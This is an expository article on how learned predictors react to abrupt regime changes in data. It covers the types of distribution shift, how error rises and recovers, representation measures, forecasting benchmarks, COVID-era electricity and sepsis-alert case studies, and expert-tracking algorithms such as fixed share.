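# How learned predictors respond to abrupt regime changes, and what happens to their internal representations

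## What a regime change is

A regime change is an abrupt replacement of one data-generating process by another. For example, a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, a government rewrites its tax law, or a pandemic changes what people buy within weeks. A predictor that learned from the old data then usually makes larger errors, and it may recover quickly, slowly or never. Economists, statisticians, machine-learning researchers and neuroscientists have worked on the problem, often separately. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, found that different communities had developed similar methods under different names. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe much the same problem within reinforcement learning.

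A predictor is a rule that takes an input, x, and returns a guess about a target, y. For example, a spam filter takes an email and guesses whether it is spam. A learned predictor gets its rule from a training procedure, which adjusts the predictor's internal numbers (the weights, in a neural network) until its guesses on past examples come close to the true targets. The data-generating process is whatever produces the pairs of x and y. It is usually described mathematically by a joint probability distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and target.

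A process is stationary when its statistics do not change over time. In the strict sense, this means that the joint distribution of observations at any set of time points stays the same when all the points are moved forward by the same amount. A regime is a stretch of time during which the process stays the same, and a change point is the moment when another process replaces it. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, add that a stretch counts as stable only if the distribution holds for some minimum time. They do not specify that minimum because a sensible value differs between fields.

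Whether a jump counts as a break also depends on how much the model includes. *Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) starts with an economic series whose average level jumps at some date, so that one equation fits the years before the jump and another fits the years after. Hamilton argues that these two equations are not a complete model of the data, because nobody at the start could have predicted the jump with certainty. A complete model also needs a hidden variable for the current regime and a probability of moving from each regime to the other. The process it describes can be strictly stationary even though its regimes keep changing, provided that the probability of being in each regime is the same at every date.

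The word "nonstationary" can mislead for this reason. Min and Russo (2023) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* that in work on bandits (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs), it means only that the hidden state may change over time. In probability theory, it means that moments differ in ways one could have predicted, as day and night do. For a learned predictor, what matters in practice is what its training data contained. A jump unlike anything in one predictor's training data can be routine for another that trained on thousands of sequences with jumps.

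### Which part of the process changes

The joint distribution P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), how likely each target is given the input. In an example from Gama and colleagues that covers the main cases, a program sorts property news into relevant and irrelevant articles for a reader looking for an apartment. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not.

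If the site gets a new editor and the writing style changes while the reader's interests stay the same, P(x) has changed but P(y|x) has not. This is covariate shift. If a crisis instead brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, all in the old style, the share of relevant articles, P(y), has changed. Relevant articles still look the same, so P(x|y) has not changed. This is label shift. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, an article that would have been relevant last week is now irrelevant. P(y|x) has changed, which is concept shift.

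Label shift fits this factorisation awkwardly because it is defined using the other one, P(y)P(x|y). A change in P(y) will usually alter both P(x) and P(y|x). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) illustrates this with an outbreak of disease. To use invented numbers, if 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people cough, and 1% of the population is ill, then about 7% of people who cough are ill. If the outbreak raises the prevalence to 10%, that figure rises to 47%, although the disease still affects the body in the same way. A predictor trained before the outbreak is now badly wrong about coughs, but correcting the prevalence it assumes fixes the error. No single-number correction works if the disease starts to produce different symptoms, which is why *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) separates the two cases.

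A concept shift can be invisible in the inputs. Webb and colleagues imagine two products that sell in equal numbers, each defective 10% of the time, until the maker halves the defect rate of one. Sales stay the same, so the change shows up only in the defect reports. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case. If every "cat" label became "dog" overnight and the reverse, while the same pictures kept coming in, nobody could detect the change without the new labels.

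The kind of shift also depends on which inputs the predictor receives. If a model predicts electricity demand from the hour of the day alone, a cold spell causes concept shift, because it raises demand at every hour. If the model also received the temperature, the cold spell would only produce unusual inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequent changes in P(y|x) in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders (unmeasured causes of both input and target). In computer vision, where people label images consistently, changes in P(x) are more common. Many real changes combine different kinds of shift, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses one such combination, a label shift and a covariate shift in succession.

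### Sudden changes, slow changes and outliers

Changes also differ in speed. Webb and colleagues measure a change by its duration and its magnitude, which is the distance between the distributions at its start and end. A change is abrupt if its duration falls below a threshold, which again depends on the field. The sensor's recalibration is an abrupt change. In a gradual change, the old and new processes alternate for a while, as when the property reader moves on to holiday homes but keeps going back to the apartments. Gama and colleagues distinguish this from incremental change, which passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. A change is recurring when an earlier regime comes back, as happens in fashion. An abrupt change can also be recurring, because recurrence depends only on which regime arrives.

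At the first surprising observation, an abrupt change looks just like an outlier, a one-off deviation after which the old process continues. A predictor should adapt to a change but ignore an outlier. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) requires the new process to hold for some time before it counts as a change, so a detector must wait for more data or rely on prior knowledge of what kind of surprise is likely.

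People take the kind of change they expect into account when they learn from a surprise. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019), participants placed a shield on a circle to block balls from a hidden cannon at its centre. In one condition, the cannon kept its aim for an unpredictable time and then swung to a random new direction. In the other, its aim drifted slowly, and an occasional stray ball landed at a random point on the circle. A surprising ball made people correct the shield by a larger fraction of their miss when they expected the cannon to swing, and by a smaller fraction when they expected strays. The P300, an electrical brain response to surprising events, grew in both conditions, so surprise alone did not determine how much people learned. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state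 transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* reports the same difference in how far people updated after extreme errors.

### Three kinds of predictor

What a predictor can do after a change point depends on which data reach it and what those data can alter.

A frozen predictor receives new inputs but no feedback on its mistakes, so its rule stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning describes a cat door with an image classifier that the maker trains once, ships and never updates. Often the regime changes between training and deployment, so such a predictor starts work in the wrong regime and never encounters a change point while in use. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish this case from changes during operation.

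A predictor that adapts from context also keeps its weights fixed, but its input includes recent observations along with their true targets. Large language models and many newer forecasting models can work this way. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) study this in a small setting in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*. A transformer, the network design behind language models, receives a sequence of 30 input–target pairs, and the linear rule connecting input to target changes somewhere between the 10th and the 20th pair. In the simplest version of the task, nothing marks the change, so the network has to infer from the pairs which of them still apply. It learned to do this earlier by training on many sequences that each contained a change.

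Having recent observations as input is not enough for a predictor to adapt to a regime change. Hamilton's simplest forecast is a constant plus a fraction of the last value, c₁ + φyₜ₋₁. When the true constant jumps from c₁ to c₂, the forecasts move with the data but continue to miss by c₂ − c₁ on average, because the rule doesn't use its past errors to update the constant.

The remaining kind of predictor updates its weights. Gama and colleagues describe a loop in which the program makes a prediction, waits for the true target, computes the error, and adjusts the model before the next input. The wait may last only minutes for a spam filter, whose users can report mistakes, but a lender needs years to find out who defaults. If the program discards each example after use, the weights hold its only record of the old regime, and new learning can overwrite it. After many changes, a network may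 also lose some of its ability to learn. The different kinds of predictor can also be combined; for example, a company can retrain a model every few months and let it adapt from context in between.

### Representations and how to measure them

A neural network computes in layers. Each input produces a pattern of activations in each layer, one number per unit, and this pattern is the network's representation of the input at that layer. The last step, the readout, turns the representation into a prediction. When a network's predictions get worse, the error rate alone does not show whether the representation changed, the readout changed, or both.

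In *Latent Space Evolution under Incremental Learning with Concept Drift*, Bourbeau and Durand trained a small network on 25,000 handwritten digits, then on 25,000 more in which one digit was ten times rarer than the others. This is a label shift, and also a covariate shift, because a picture of a four is always a four. When fours were scarce, overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, but accuracy on fours fell by 21. To see how the representations had changed, the researchers also trained a decoder to turn them back into images. The reconstructed fours had shifted towards nines. An eight had also shifted towards a three, even though eights were not scarce, and errors on eights rose from 1.3% to 8.2%. The network had only two hidden layers of 20 units, and the reconstructed images are only a handful of examples, so the result is at most suggestive for larger systems.

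Pictures like these are hard to compare across networks, so researchers more often use two numerical tools. The first is the linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Researchers run labelled inputs through the network, record the activations at one layer, fit the classifier on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover the label, but not that the network uses that information. After a regime change, researchers can reuse an old probe to test whether the information still lies in the same directions, or fit a new one to test whether a linear classifier can still find it at all.

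Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no labels. It compares two sets of activations for the same inputs, for instance from one layer before and after training on a new regime. Write them as tables X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version of the score is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether inputs that resemble each other in X also do so in Y. It stays at 1 if units swap places, or if the whole pattern rotates or grows by a common factor.

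A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose a layer has two equally active, uncorrelated units. If training multiplies one unit's activity by ten, CKA drops to 0.71, but a fresh probe can still recover everything it could before. If one unit stops responding instead, CKA also drops to 0.71, but any information that only that unit carried is lost. A low score therefore shows that a representation has reorganised, but a probe is needed to determine whether information was lost.

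### A running example

The simplest useful example of a regime change is a series of single numbers, each equal to a mean plus noise, yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, where the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean μₜ is 0 for the first 100 observations and 3 from observation 101 onwards. This is Hamilton's series with φ = 0, c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 3. There is no separate input, so P(x) plays no part and the whole change is in the target, which makes this the simplest form of concept shift. The jump is three times the standard deviation of the noise. It is easy to see in a plot, but one observation does not prove that the mean has changed, since the old regime yields a value of 3 or more about once in 740 observations.

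All three kinds of predictor have a simple form here. The frozen predictor has learned the old mean, so it always predicts 0. One that adapts from context might predict the average of the last several observations. One that updates its weights can store a single number and move it part of the way towards each new observation. For each predictor, we can measure how far the error rises after observation 100, how it falls again, and how long that takes. The last question, what changes inside the predictor, requires a network with representations, because a single stored number is too simple to answer it.

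## How far prediction error rises when the regime changes

In the running example, the frozen predictor always predicts 0. For the first 100 observations the target is pure noise with variance 1, so the expected squared error is 1. From observation 101 onwards the target is 3 + ε, and the expected squared error becomes

E[(3 + ε)²] = 9 + 6·E[ε] + E[ε²] = 9 + 0 + 1 = 10.

When the mean jumps by 3 and the predictor still predicts the old mean, its mean squared error rises from 1 to 10. Of that 10, 1 is noise that no predictor could remove. The other 9 is excess error, which equals the squared distance between the old and new means, so a jump twice as large would quadruple it. The mean absolute error rises less than fourfold, from 0.80 to 3.00. An interval of ±1.64 around the prediction contains 90% of observations in the old regime but only about 9% in the new one.

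At observation 101, the two adaptive predictors, a running average and a stored number that moves towards each new value, do no better than the frozen predictor. Both are still close to 0 because neither has received any data from the new regime. They differ from the frozen predictor only in how quickly their error falls afterwards.

The noise can change along with the mean. If its variance goes from σ₁² to σ₂², the expected squared error changes by σ₂² − σ₁² plus the excess error from still predicting the old mean. This sum can be negative, so the error can fall even though the predictor's rule is now wrong. For example, if the mean moves by 0.5 and the noise variance halves from 1 to 0.5, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.75.

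### Which changes are costly

In linear regression, the target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, y = w₁ᵀx + ε, where w₁ is the list of weights. Suppose a frozen predictor has learned w₁ exactly and the true weights then change to w₂. Its error on an input x is (w₂ − w₁)ᵀx + ε. Squaring this and averaging over the inputs gives the noise variance plus

excess error = (w₁ − w₂)ᵀ S (w₁ − w₂).

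S = E[xxᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the inputs in the new regime, a table of the average product of every pair of inputs. The running example is the special case with a single input that always equals 1.

The matrix S determines how much each part of the change raises the error. Take two uncorrelated inputs with mean zero, one with variance 4 and one with variance 0.01. If the weight on the first changes by 1, the expected squared error rises by 4, while the same change in the weight on the second raises it by only 0.01. A predictor's estimate of a relation can therefore be badly wrong for a long time and add almost no error, as long as the inputs rarely take the values at which that relation matters. The error may rise later, when the distribution of the inputs changes. If the variance of the second input grows to 4, the same mistake in its weight also adds 4 to the expected squared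 error.

The formula also shows that covariate shift is harmless if the true weights have not changed and the predictor's weights match them exactly, because the excess is then zero for any S. A real predictor only has estimates of the weights, and a small error along a direction that was rare in training can greatly increase prediction error if that direction becomes common. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable) is still minimax optimal if the model can represent the true relation. Its worst-case error matches the lower limit that holds for every method, even though it makes no correction for the new inputs.

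Prediction error can rise sharply when the inputs change, even if P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise, and the predictor is a straight line fitted to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, and its mean squared error is about 0.006. If the inputs move to the range between 1 and 2, the error rises to about 1.3. A more flexible model could represent the curve, but its training data would still do little to constrain its predictions for inputs above 1.

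### When more training data raises the error

Under concept shift, a predictor that learned the old regime more thoroughly can do worse in the new one. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn show this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero when data are scarce. They analyse how its error in a new regime depends on the amount of training data from the old one.

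The two extremes carry most of the argument. With no data, the penalty leaves every weight at zero, and the excess error is w₂ᵀSw₂. With unlimited data, the predictor learns w₁ exactly and the excess is the expression derived above. If the inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, S drops out, and the comparison is between ‖w₂‖² and ‖w₁ − w₂‖². These are the squared distances from the new weights to zero and to the old weights. Old data therefore help when the new weights lie closer to the old ones than to zero. Expanding the second square turns this into

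κ cos θ > 1/2,

where κ is the length of w₂ divided by the length of w₁, and θ is the angle between them.

The threshold is half the old size if the weights shrink without changing direction, and 60 degrees if they rotate without changing length. If some inputs lose all their effect and the others keep theirs, old data help only if the inputs that still matter held more than half of the total squared weight. The threshold does not depend on the amount of noise. Between the two extremes, the error changes steadily in one direction, provided the penalty is the best one for the old regime.

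When the inputs differ in variance, the error after a regime change can first fall and then rise as the predictor is trained on more data from before the change. A predictor needs more data to learn the effect of an input that varies little. If the regime change affects only such inputs, the predictor learns the relations that stay the same before it learns the ones that change. If the change affects the inputs that vary most, it learns them in the opposite order, so the error can rise first and then fall.

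Nguyen and colleagues also tested this outside ridge regression. They trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule with 32 inputs from example pairs in its context, then made the last target follow a different rule from the earlier pairs. The errors closely matched the theory, and when the rule changed strongly, a longer context increased them. They also trained classifiers on pictures of digits and clothing, and scrambled the low-variance components of the test pictures so that those components no longer carried information about the label. With most components scrambled, classifiers trained on more pictures did worse.

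The exact formulas hold only for linear models with many inputs. The result also applies only to a predictor trained without data from the new regime, so it doesn't justify discarding old data once new data arrive.

### A large shift can do no harm

It would be convenient to measure how far the data have moved and read off the damage. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, show why this can fail for many modern forecasting models. These models receive a window of recent values, the context, and standardise it before predicting. They subtract the window's mean m(x), divide by its standard deviation s(x), forecast in the standardised units, and convert the result back. If g stands for everything the network does in between, the forecast is

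f(x) = s(x) · g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x).

Now multiply every value in the window by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a·m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s(x). The standardised window is then

(ax + b − a·m(x) − b) / (a·s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x),

which is the same as before, so g returns the same output. Converting back gives

f(ax + b) = a·s(x)·g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + a·m(x) + b = a·f(x) + b.

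A predictor is affine equivariant if shifting or rescaling its context shifts or rescales its forecast in the same way. If a new regime adds b to both the context and the future, the forecast also moves by b and the error stays the same. Yet the Wasserstein-1 distance, a common measure of shift, equals |b|, which can be arbitrarily large. This distance is the smallest average amount by which the old readings must move to match the new ones. If the regime multiplies everything by a, the absolute error scales by |a|, and the error relative to the size of the data does not change.

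The proof holds for any g. Bishi and colleagues checked it on two released models, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 2.5. Doubling the values in a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to each value changed its error by 0.78%, which the researchers attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM deviated by less than one part in a million.

However, the proposition applies only when the whole context lies in the new regime. In the running example, a context of 50 values at observation 111 holds 40 from the old regime and 10 from the new one. This context contains a step, so no single a and b can turn the earlier windows into it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the period just after the change point, while the context still holds values from the old regime.

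### The traffic audit

Bishi and colleagues also tested how well measures of shift severity predict the rise in error on real traffic data. They ran both models with fixed weights on data from 1,248 road sensors in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and San Diego. In each dataset they compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group in another location. These differences are recurring or spatial rather than one-off breaks, but they allow the same comparison of shift and error in nine settings.

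In seven of the nine shifts, the models did as well as before or better. The exceptions were held-out sensors in Los Angeles, where errors rose by about 20%, and weekends in San Diego, where they rose by 28.6% for Chronos-2 and 8.4% for TimesFM. Weekends were the mildest shift in the San Diego dataset, with a Wasserstein-1 distance of 55, compared with 93 for held-out sensors and 142 for off-peak hours. Both models' errors fell by about a third in off-peak hours, even though that shift was the most severe.

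Part of the reason is that quiet roads are easier to predict, as in the case of falling noise described above. The rank correlation between severity and harm was −0.47 in the raw errors (p = 0.20) and 0.02 when the researchers allowed for this by measuring skill relative to a plain historical average. Nine settings are too few to show that severity doesn't predict harm, and Bishi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison across separate datasets that found correlations above 0.60. The count of harmless settings is also somewhat uncertain. It drops to six under another way of grouping the San Diego sensors, and Chronos-2's off-peak error in San Diego rose by 63% relative to the lower traffic volumes. When the researchers resampled the days, the weekend rise stayed above zero for Chronos-2 (13% to 45%) but not for TimesFM (−2% to 20%).

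In San Diego, the historical average was off by 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes on weekends, against 27.9 over the whole test period, so weekends were not inherently hard to predict. Chronos-2 was off by 26.1 on weekends. Its error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. Its 128-hour context may explain part of this difference, because for most of a Saturday it holds only weekdays and the hours of that Saturday so far, whereas by Sunday it contains a full Saturday. This can't be the whole explanation, because the contexts in the other two datasets cover only 43 hours and error did not rise on weekends there.

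The researchers then tried test-time adaptation, which updates a model during use from its inputs alone. They tuned the method on weekdays, where it reduced the training loss by 13.1%. On weekends it increased that loss by 8.3% and raised the error from 26.1 to 27.8. The error depended largely on whether the training data included any weekends. Graph WaveNet, a traffic model, had an error of 15.4 after training on a sample that included weekends, and 29.3 after training on a similar amount of weekday-only data. For the frozen models, the most effective fix was to check the calendar and use the historical average on weekends.

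### Errors around the change point

Average error over a whole test set can hide how well a model predicts during regime changes, because most of the data come from stable periods. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) grouped traffic forecasts by the speeds recorded during the forecast period. They classed a period as free-flowing if speeds stayed above 55 mph, congested if they stayed below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise. They tested three pretrained models, all older than Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on data from sensors where congestion is common.

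For forecasts one hour ahead on the Bay Area data, the average error was about 3 mph overall and about 11 mph in transitions. In transitions, the 90% prediction intervals of the worst model, Chronos-Bolt, contained the true speed only 54.9% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the forecasts. On a road at the edge of a jam, traffic will probably either keep flowing at around 65 mph or slow to around 15, but the models' forecasts have a single peak in between. If the two outcomes are equally likely, every point forecast from 15 to 65 has the same expected absolute error, 25 mph. A better model cannot lower this error without information about which outcome will occur, but it can give an interval that includes both. Mixing in historical speeds from the same sensor raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage to 71.2%, whereas widening its intervals in response to recent misses raised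 it only to 56.1%.

These figures probably overstate the failure, because the categories depend on the speeds the models had to predict. A calibrated forecaster that gives a jam a 3% chance may correctly leave it out of a 90% interval, and will then miss every jam that occurs. But a lookup of historical speeds reached about 82% coverage in the same transitions, so categorizing cases by their outcomes does not explain the whole gap.

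Simulated data allow a cleaner test because the same series can be generated with and without a break. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) generated monthly series of 144 values and added one permanent level shift, three times the typical series' standard deviation, at different distances from the start of the forecast. Three methods then predicted the last 18 months. Seasonal naive repeats the last 12 months, AutoETS fits exponential smoothing to the whole history, and NHITS is a small neural network that receives only the last 18 values. The table shows how much the shift increased each method's error, in units of the average error of a seasonal naive forecast on the history without the shift.

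| Position of the level shift | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

The pattern follows from how much history each method uses. Seasonal naive is unaffected by a shift more than a year old, but when the shift is six months old, half of the season it copies is still at the old level. AutoETS has slightly higher error after any old shift, but its error rises far less than the others' when the shift is six months old. The error of NHITS hardly changes for shifts outside its 18-month input and rises sharply for recent shifts inside it (the value at exactly 18 months is very uncertain). A shift during the forecast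 period raises error about equally for all three, because the history contains no sign of it.

NHITS was the most accurate of the three without a shift, but its accuracy fell the most when there was a recent one. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a larger benchmark, which corrupted the histories given to 21 forecasting models. The models that were most accurate on clean data tended to be the least robust. But the benchmark left the future uncorrupted, so a model scored worse for following an apparent change that would have persisted in a true regime change. The benchmark is therefore closer to a test of resisting outliers than of adapting to regime changes.

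A past break can also make a forecaster overestimate its uncertainty. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) placed a jump of ten noise standard deviations 70% of the way through each history and compared classical methods with Google's TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3's point forecasts were only mildly better, but the intervals differed more. The classical methods treated the jump as ordinary variability, so their 80% intervals became very wide and contained 97% to 100% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%.

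### The lockdowns of spring 2020

France's COVID-19 lockdown in March 2020 closed non-essential businesses and kept people at home, and electricity demand fell within days. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured how this affected a model of the type that the utility EDF uses as its main forecasting tool. The model predicts demand from the calendar, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019 and did not update it afterwards.

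From September 2019 to mid-March 2020, the forecasting model's average error was 1.39% of electricity demand. It rose to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown and was still 3.12% from mid-April to early June. The root mean squared error rose from 1,085 to 2,961 megawatts in the first month, so the mean squared error grew about sevenfold. The study used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so these figures exclude errors in predicting the weather. In practice, experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

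Even with recent demand as an input, the model kept overpredicting, much like Hamilton's simplest forecast after a change in its constant. When Obst and colleagues let the model adjust to the lockdown data, only the weights on earlier demand changed noticeably, which explained the overprediction. The model had learned, for instance, how much demand rises from Sunday to Monday, but during the lockdown every day resembled a Saturday and that rise largely disappeared. This was a concept shift in a relation that the model used every day, a kind of shift that raises error a lot according to the formula for linear regression. Versions that kept adapting did much better, and the best cut the first month's error to 2.73%.

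The COVID-19 pandemic did not affect all electricity demand forecasts equally. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compared grid operators' published forecasts for April 2019 and April 2020. California's went from 1.28% too high to 5.39% too high, even after manual adjustments. Germany's went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, so the error changed direction but did not grow on average.

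In hospitals, it was harder to establish whether prediction error rose. The Epic Sepsis Model warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. But hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of the alerts may have been justified. The study did not measure accuracy, so the increase in alerts could reflect a covariate shift that the model handled correctly or a concept shift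 that it did not.

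## How fast a predictor can recover, and what speed costs

To recover from a regime change, a predictor has to give new observations more influence than old ones. In a stable regime, old data are useful because averaging over many observations reduces noise. After a change point, the same data bias predictions towards the old process. A longer memory therefore makes a predictor more accurate in stable periods but slower to recover.

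The running example, where the mean jumps from 0 to 3 after observation 100, shows how large this effect is. Take an estimator that predicts the average of everything so far. After n observations from the new regime, it has averaged 100 values with mean 0 and n values with mean 3, so its expected prediction is 3n/(100 + n). Its bias, the distance between that expected prediction and the true mean, is

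3 − 3n/(100 + n) = 300/(100 + n).

The squared bias, the part of the excess error that comes from the old regime, starts at 9 and takes 849 new observations to fall below 0.1. It falls more slowly after a longer old regime. With 1,000 old observations instead of 100, it would take 8,487 new ones.

An exponential average forgets at a constant rate. It stores a single number m, and after each observation y it makes the update

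m ← m + a(y − m),

where the gain a is between 0 and 1. Every update multiplies the bias by 1 − a, so the squared bias after n new observations is 9(1 − a)²ⁿ. It falls below 0.1 after 22 observations with a gain of 0.1, and after only 4 with a gain of 0.5.

The cost of a high gain is that m also follows the noise. If m has variance v before an update, its variance afterwards is (1 − a)²v + a², since each observation carries noise with variance 1. In a long stable regime v settles at the value that the update leaves unchanged, which is

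v = a/(2 − a).

This is the steady-state excess error, which the predictor incurs on every observation even when nothing changes. It is 0.053 for gain 0.1 and 0.333 for gain 0.5. The table also includes the average of the last 19 values and a predictor that repeats the last value (a gain of 1). The last column is the sum of the squared bias of all predictions from observation 101 onwards.

| Estimator | Excess error in a stable regime | New observations until squared bias is below 0.1 | Total squared bias after the jump |
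|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all history | 0.01 at observation 100, then falling | 849 | 905 |
| Average of last 19 values | 0.053 | 17 | 62 |
| Exponential average, gain 0.1 | 0.053 | 22 | 47 |
| Exponential average, gain 0.5 | 0.333 | 4 | 12 |
| Last value only | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Compared with a gain of 0.1, a gain of 0.5 reduces total squared error by about 35 units per jump but adds 0.28 units on every observation. It is better only if jumps of this size come more often than about once every 126 observations. When jumps are rare, the best constant gain is roughly the size of the jump divided by the square root of the number of observations between jumps, or about 0.09 for jumps of 3 every 1,000 observations. A predictor with an explicit change detector can avoid a constant gain by keeping a long memory and discarding it only when the data suggest a change.

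### Time to recovery

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that speed of recovery should be the main measure of a forecasting model's adaptability. Suppose a change happens at time t₀. Let E(t) be the model's error at time t, and let E_baseline be the same model's average error over a stable period before the change. Time to recovery is then

TTR = min{k ≥ 1 : E(t₀ + k) ≤ E_baseline},

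the number of steps until the error is back at or below its old average.

Dai and colleagues argue that many regime changes come from outside the series, such as a new policy or a market crash, so a model that receives only past values can't foresee them. Every such model will make errors at the change point, and its users care about how soon those errors end. Popular benchmarks instead measure accuracy on fixed test sets, using error measures that favour smooth forecasts. Dai and colleagues accept that large pretrained models are useful for a new series with little history, but a small model fitted to the latest data can do better on the continuous streams of readings that many industrial systems produce. For the fastest recovery, they recommend giving the forecaster information about the outside event itself.

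The traffic forecasts described earlier had much larger errors during transitions than overall, which supports the complaint about averages. But the paper's main text doesn't measure any model's recovery time, and anyone who tried to measure it with the formula would run into problems.

If recovery is defined as the first time a single squared error falls to the baseline average or below, a predictor can appear to recover by luck. In the running example, the frozen predictor's squared error after the jump is (3 + ε)², which is at or below the baseline of 1 whenever ε is between −4 and −2. This happens 2.3% of the time, so the frozen predictor "recovers" after 44 observations on average, although it never adapts. Averaging the errors over many series removes the luck, but the expected error of an exponential average approaches its baseline without ever reaching it. The definition therefore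 needs a tolerance, and the recovery time depends on its size. With gain 0.1, recovery takes 22 observations if we accept a squared bias of 0.1 and 33 if we accept 0.01.

The new regime may also be harder to predict. If the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 4 at the change point, even a predictor that knows the new mean exactly has an expected squared error of 4 and never gets back to 1. In the first month of the French lockdown, the best adaptive model still had about twice the standard model's pre-lockdown error. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of slow adaptation from the effect of less predictable demand. If the noise instead falls enough, even a predictor with the wrong rule gets the shortest possible recovery time.

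The most serious problem is that the formula rewards overreaction, because it compares each model with its own baseline. A predictor that repeats the last value has an expected squared error of 2 in every stable regime, twice the unavoidable noise. Its expected error returns to 2 one observation after the jump, so it gets a perfect score. But an outlier 3 above the mean adds a total of 9 to this predictor's later squared errors, compared with 3 for a predictor with gain 0.5 and about 0.5 for one with gain 0.1.

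Time to recovery also doesn't measure the size of the errors during recovery. In the table, the average of the last 19 values recovers sooner than the exponential average with gain 0.1, but its total squared bias is larger. So time to recovery is useful only alongside the error in stable periods and a reference predictor that shows how accurate predictions can be in the new regime. Total loss relative to such a reference, called regret in online learning theory, combines all of this in one number.

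### The price of a switch

In this theory, a learner combines the forecasts of N experts, which can be any predictors. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best sequence of experts in hindsight, where the sequence may switch experts k times. The theory makes no assumptions about how the data arise. It is simplest for log loss, which is −ln of the forecast probability (or probability density) of the actual outcome.

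Suppose the running example has two experts that both forecast a normal distribution with variance 1. Expert A always uses mean 0 and expert B always uses mean 3. The standard method starts with equal weights, then multiplies each weight by the probability its expert gave each outcome. In the old regime, B's log loss is higher than A's by 4.5 per observation on average, so after 100 observations B's weight is around e⁻⁴⁵⁰. B's weight then takes about 100 observations from the new regime to match A's. Like the average over all history, this method recovers more slowly the longer the old regime lasted.

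Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this with an algorithm called fixed share. It has one setting, the switching rate s. In the version that Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, analyse, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner combines the experts' forecasts using the current weights, which all start at 1/N.
2. It observes the outcome and works out each expert's loss.
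3. It multiplies each weight by e^(−loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. It takes a fraction s of each expert's weight and divides it equally among the other experts. A weight w becomes s/(N − 1) + (1 − sN/(N − 1))w.

The last step stops any weight from falling below s/(N − 1). With s = 0.01, B still has about 1% of the weight at the change point. An observation of exactly 3 multiplies the odds in B's favour by e^4.5, or about 90. One such observation raises B's weight to 48%, and a second raises it to 98%.

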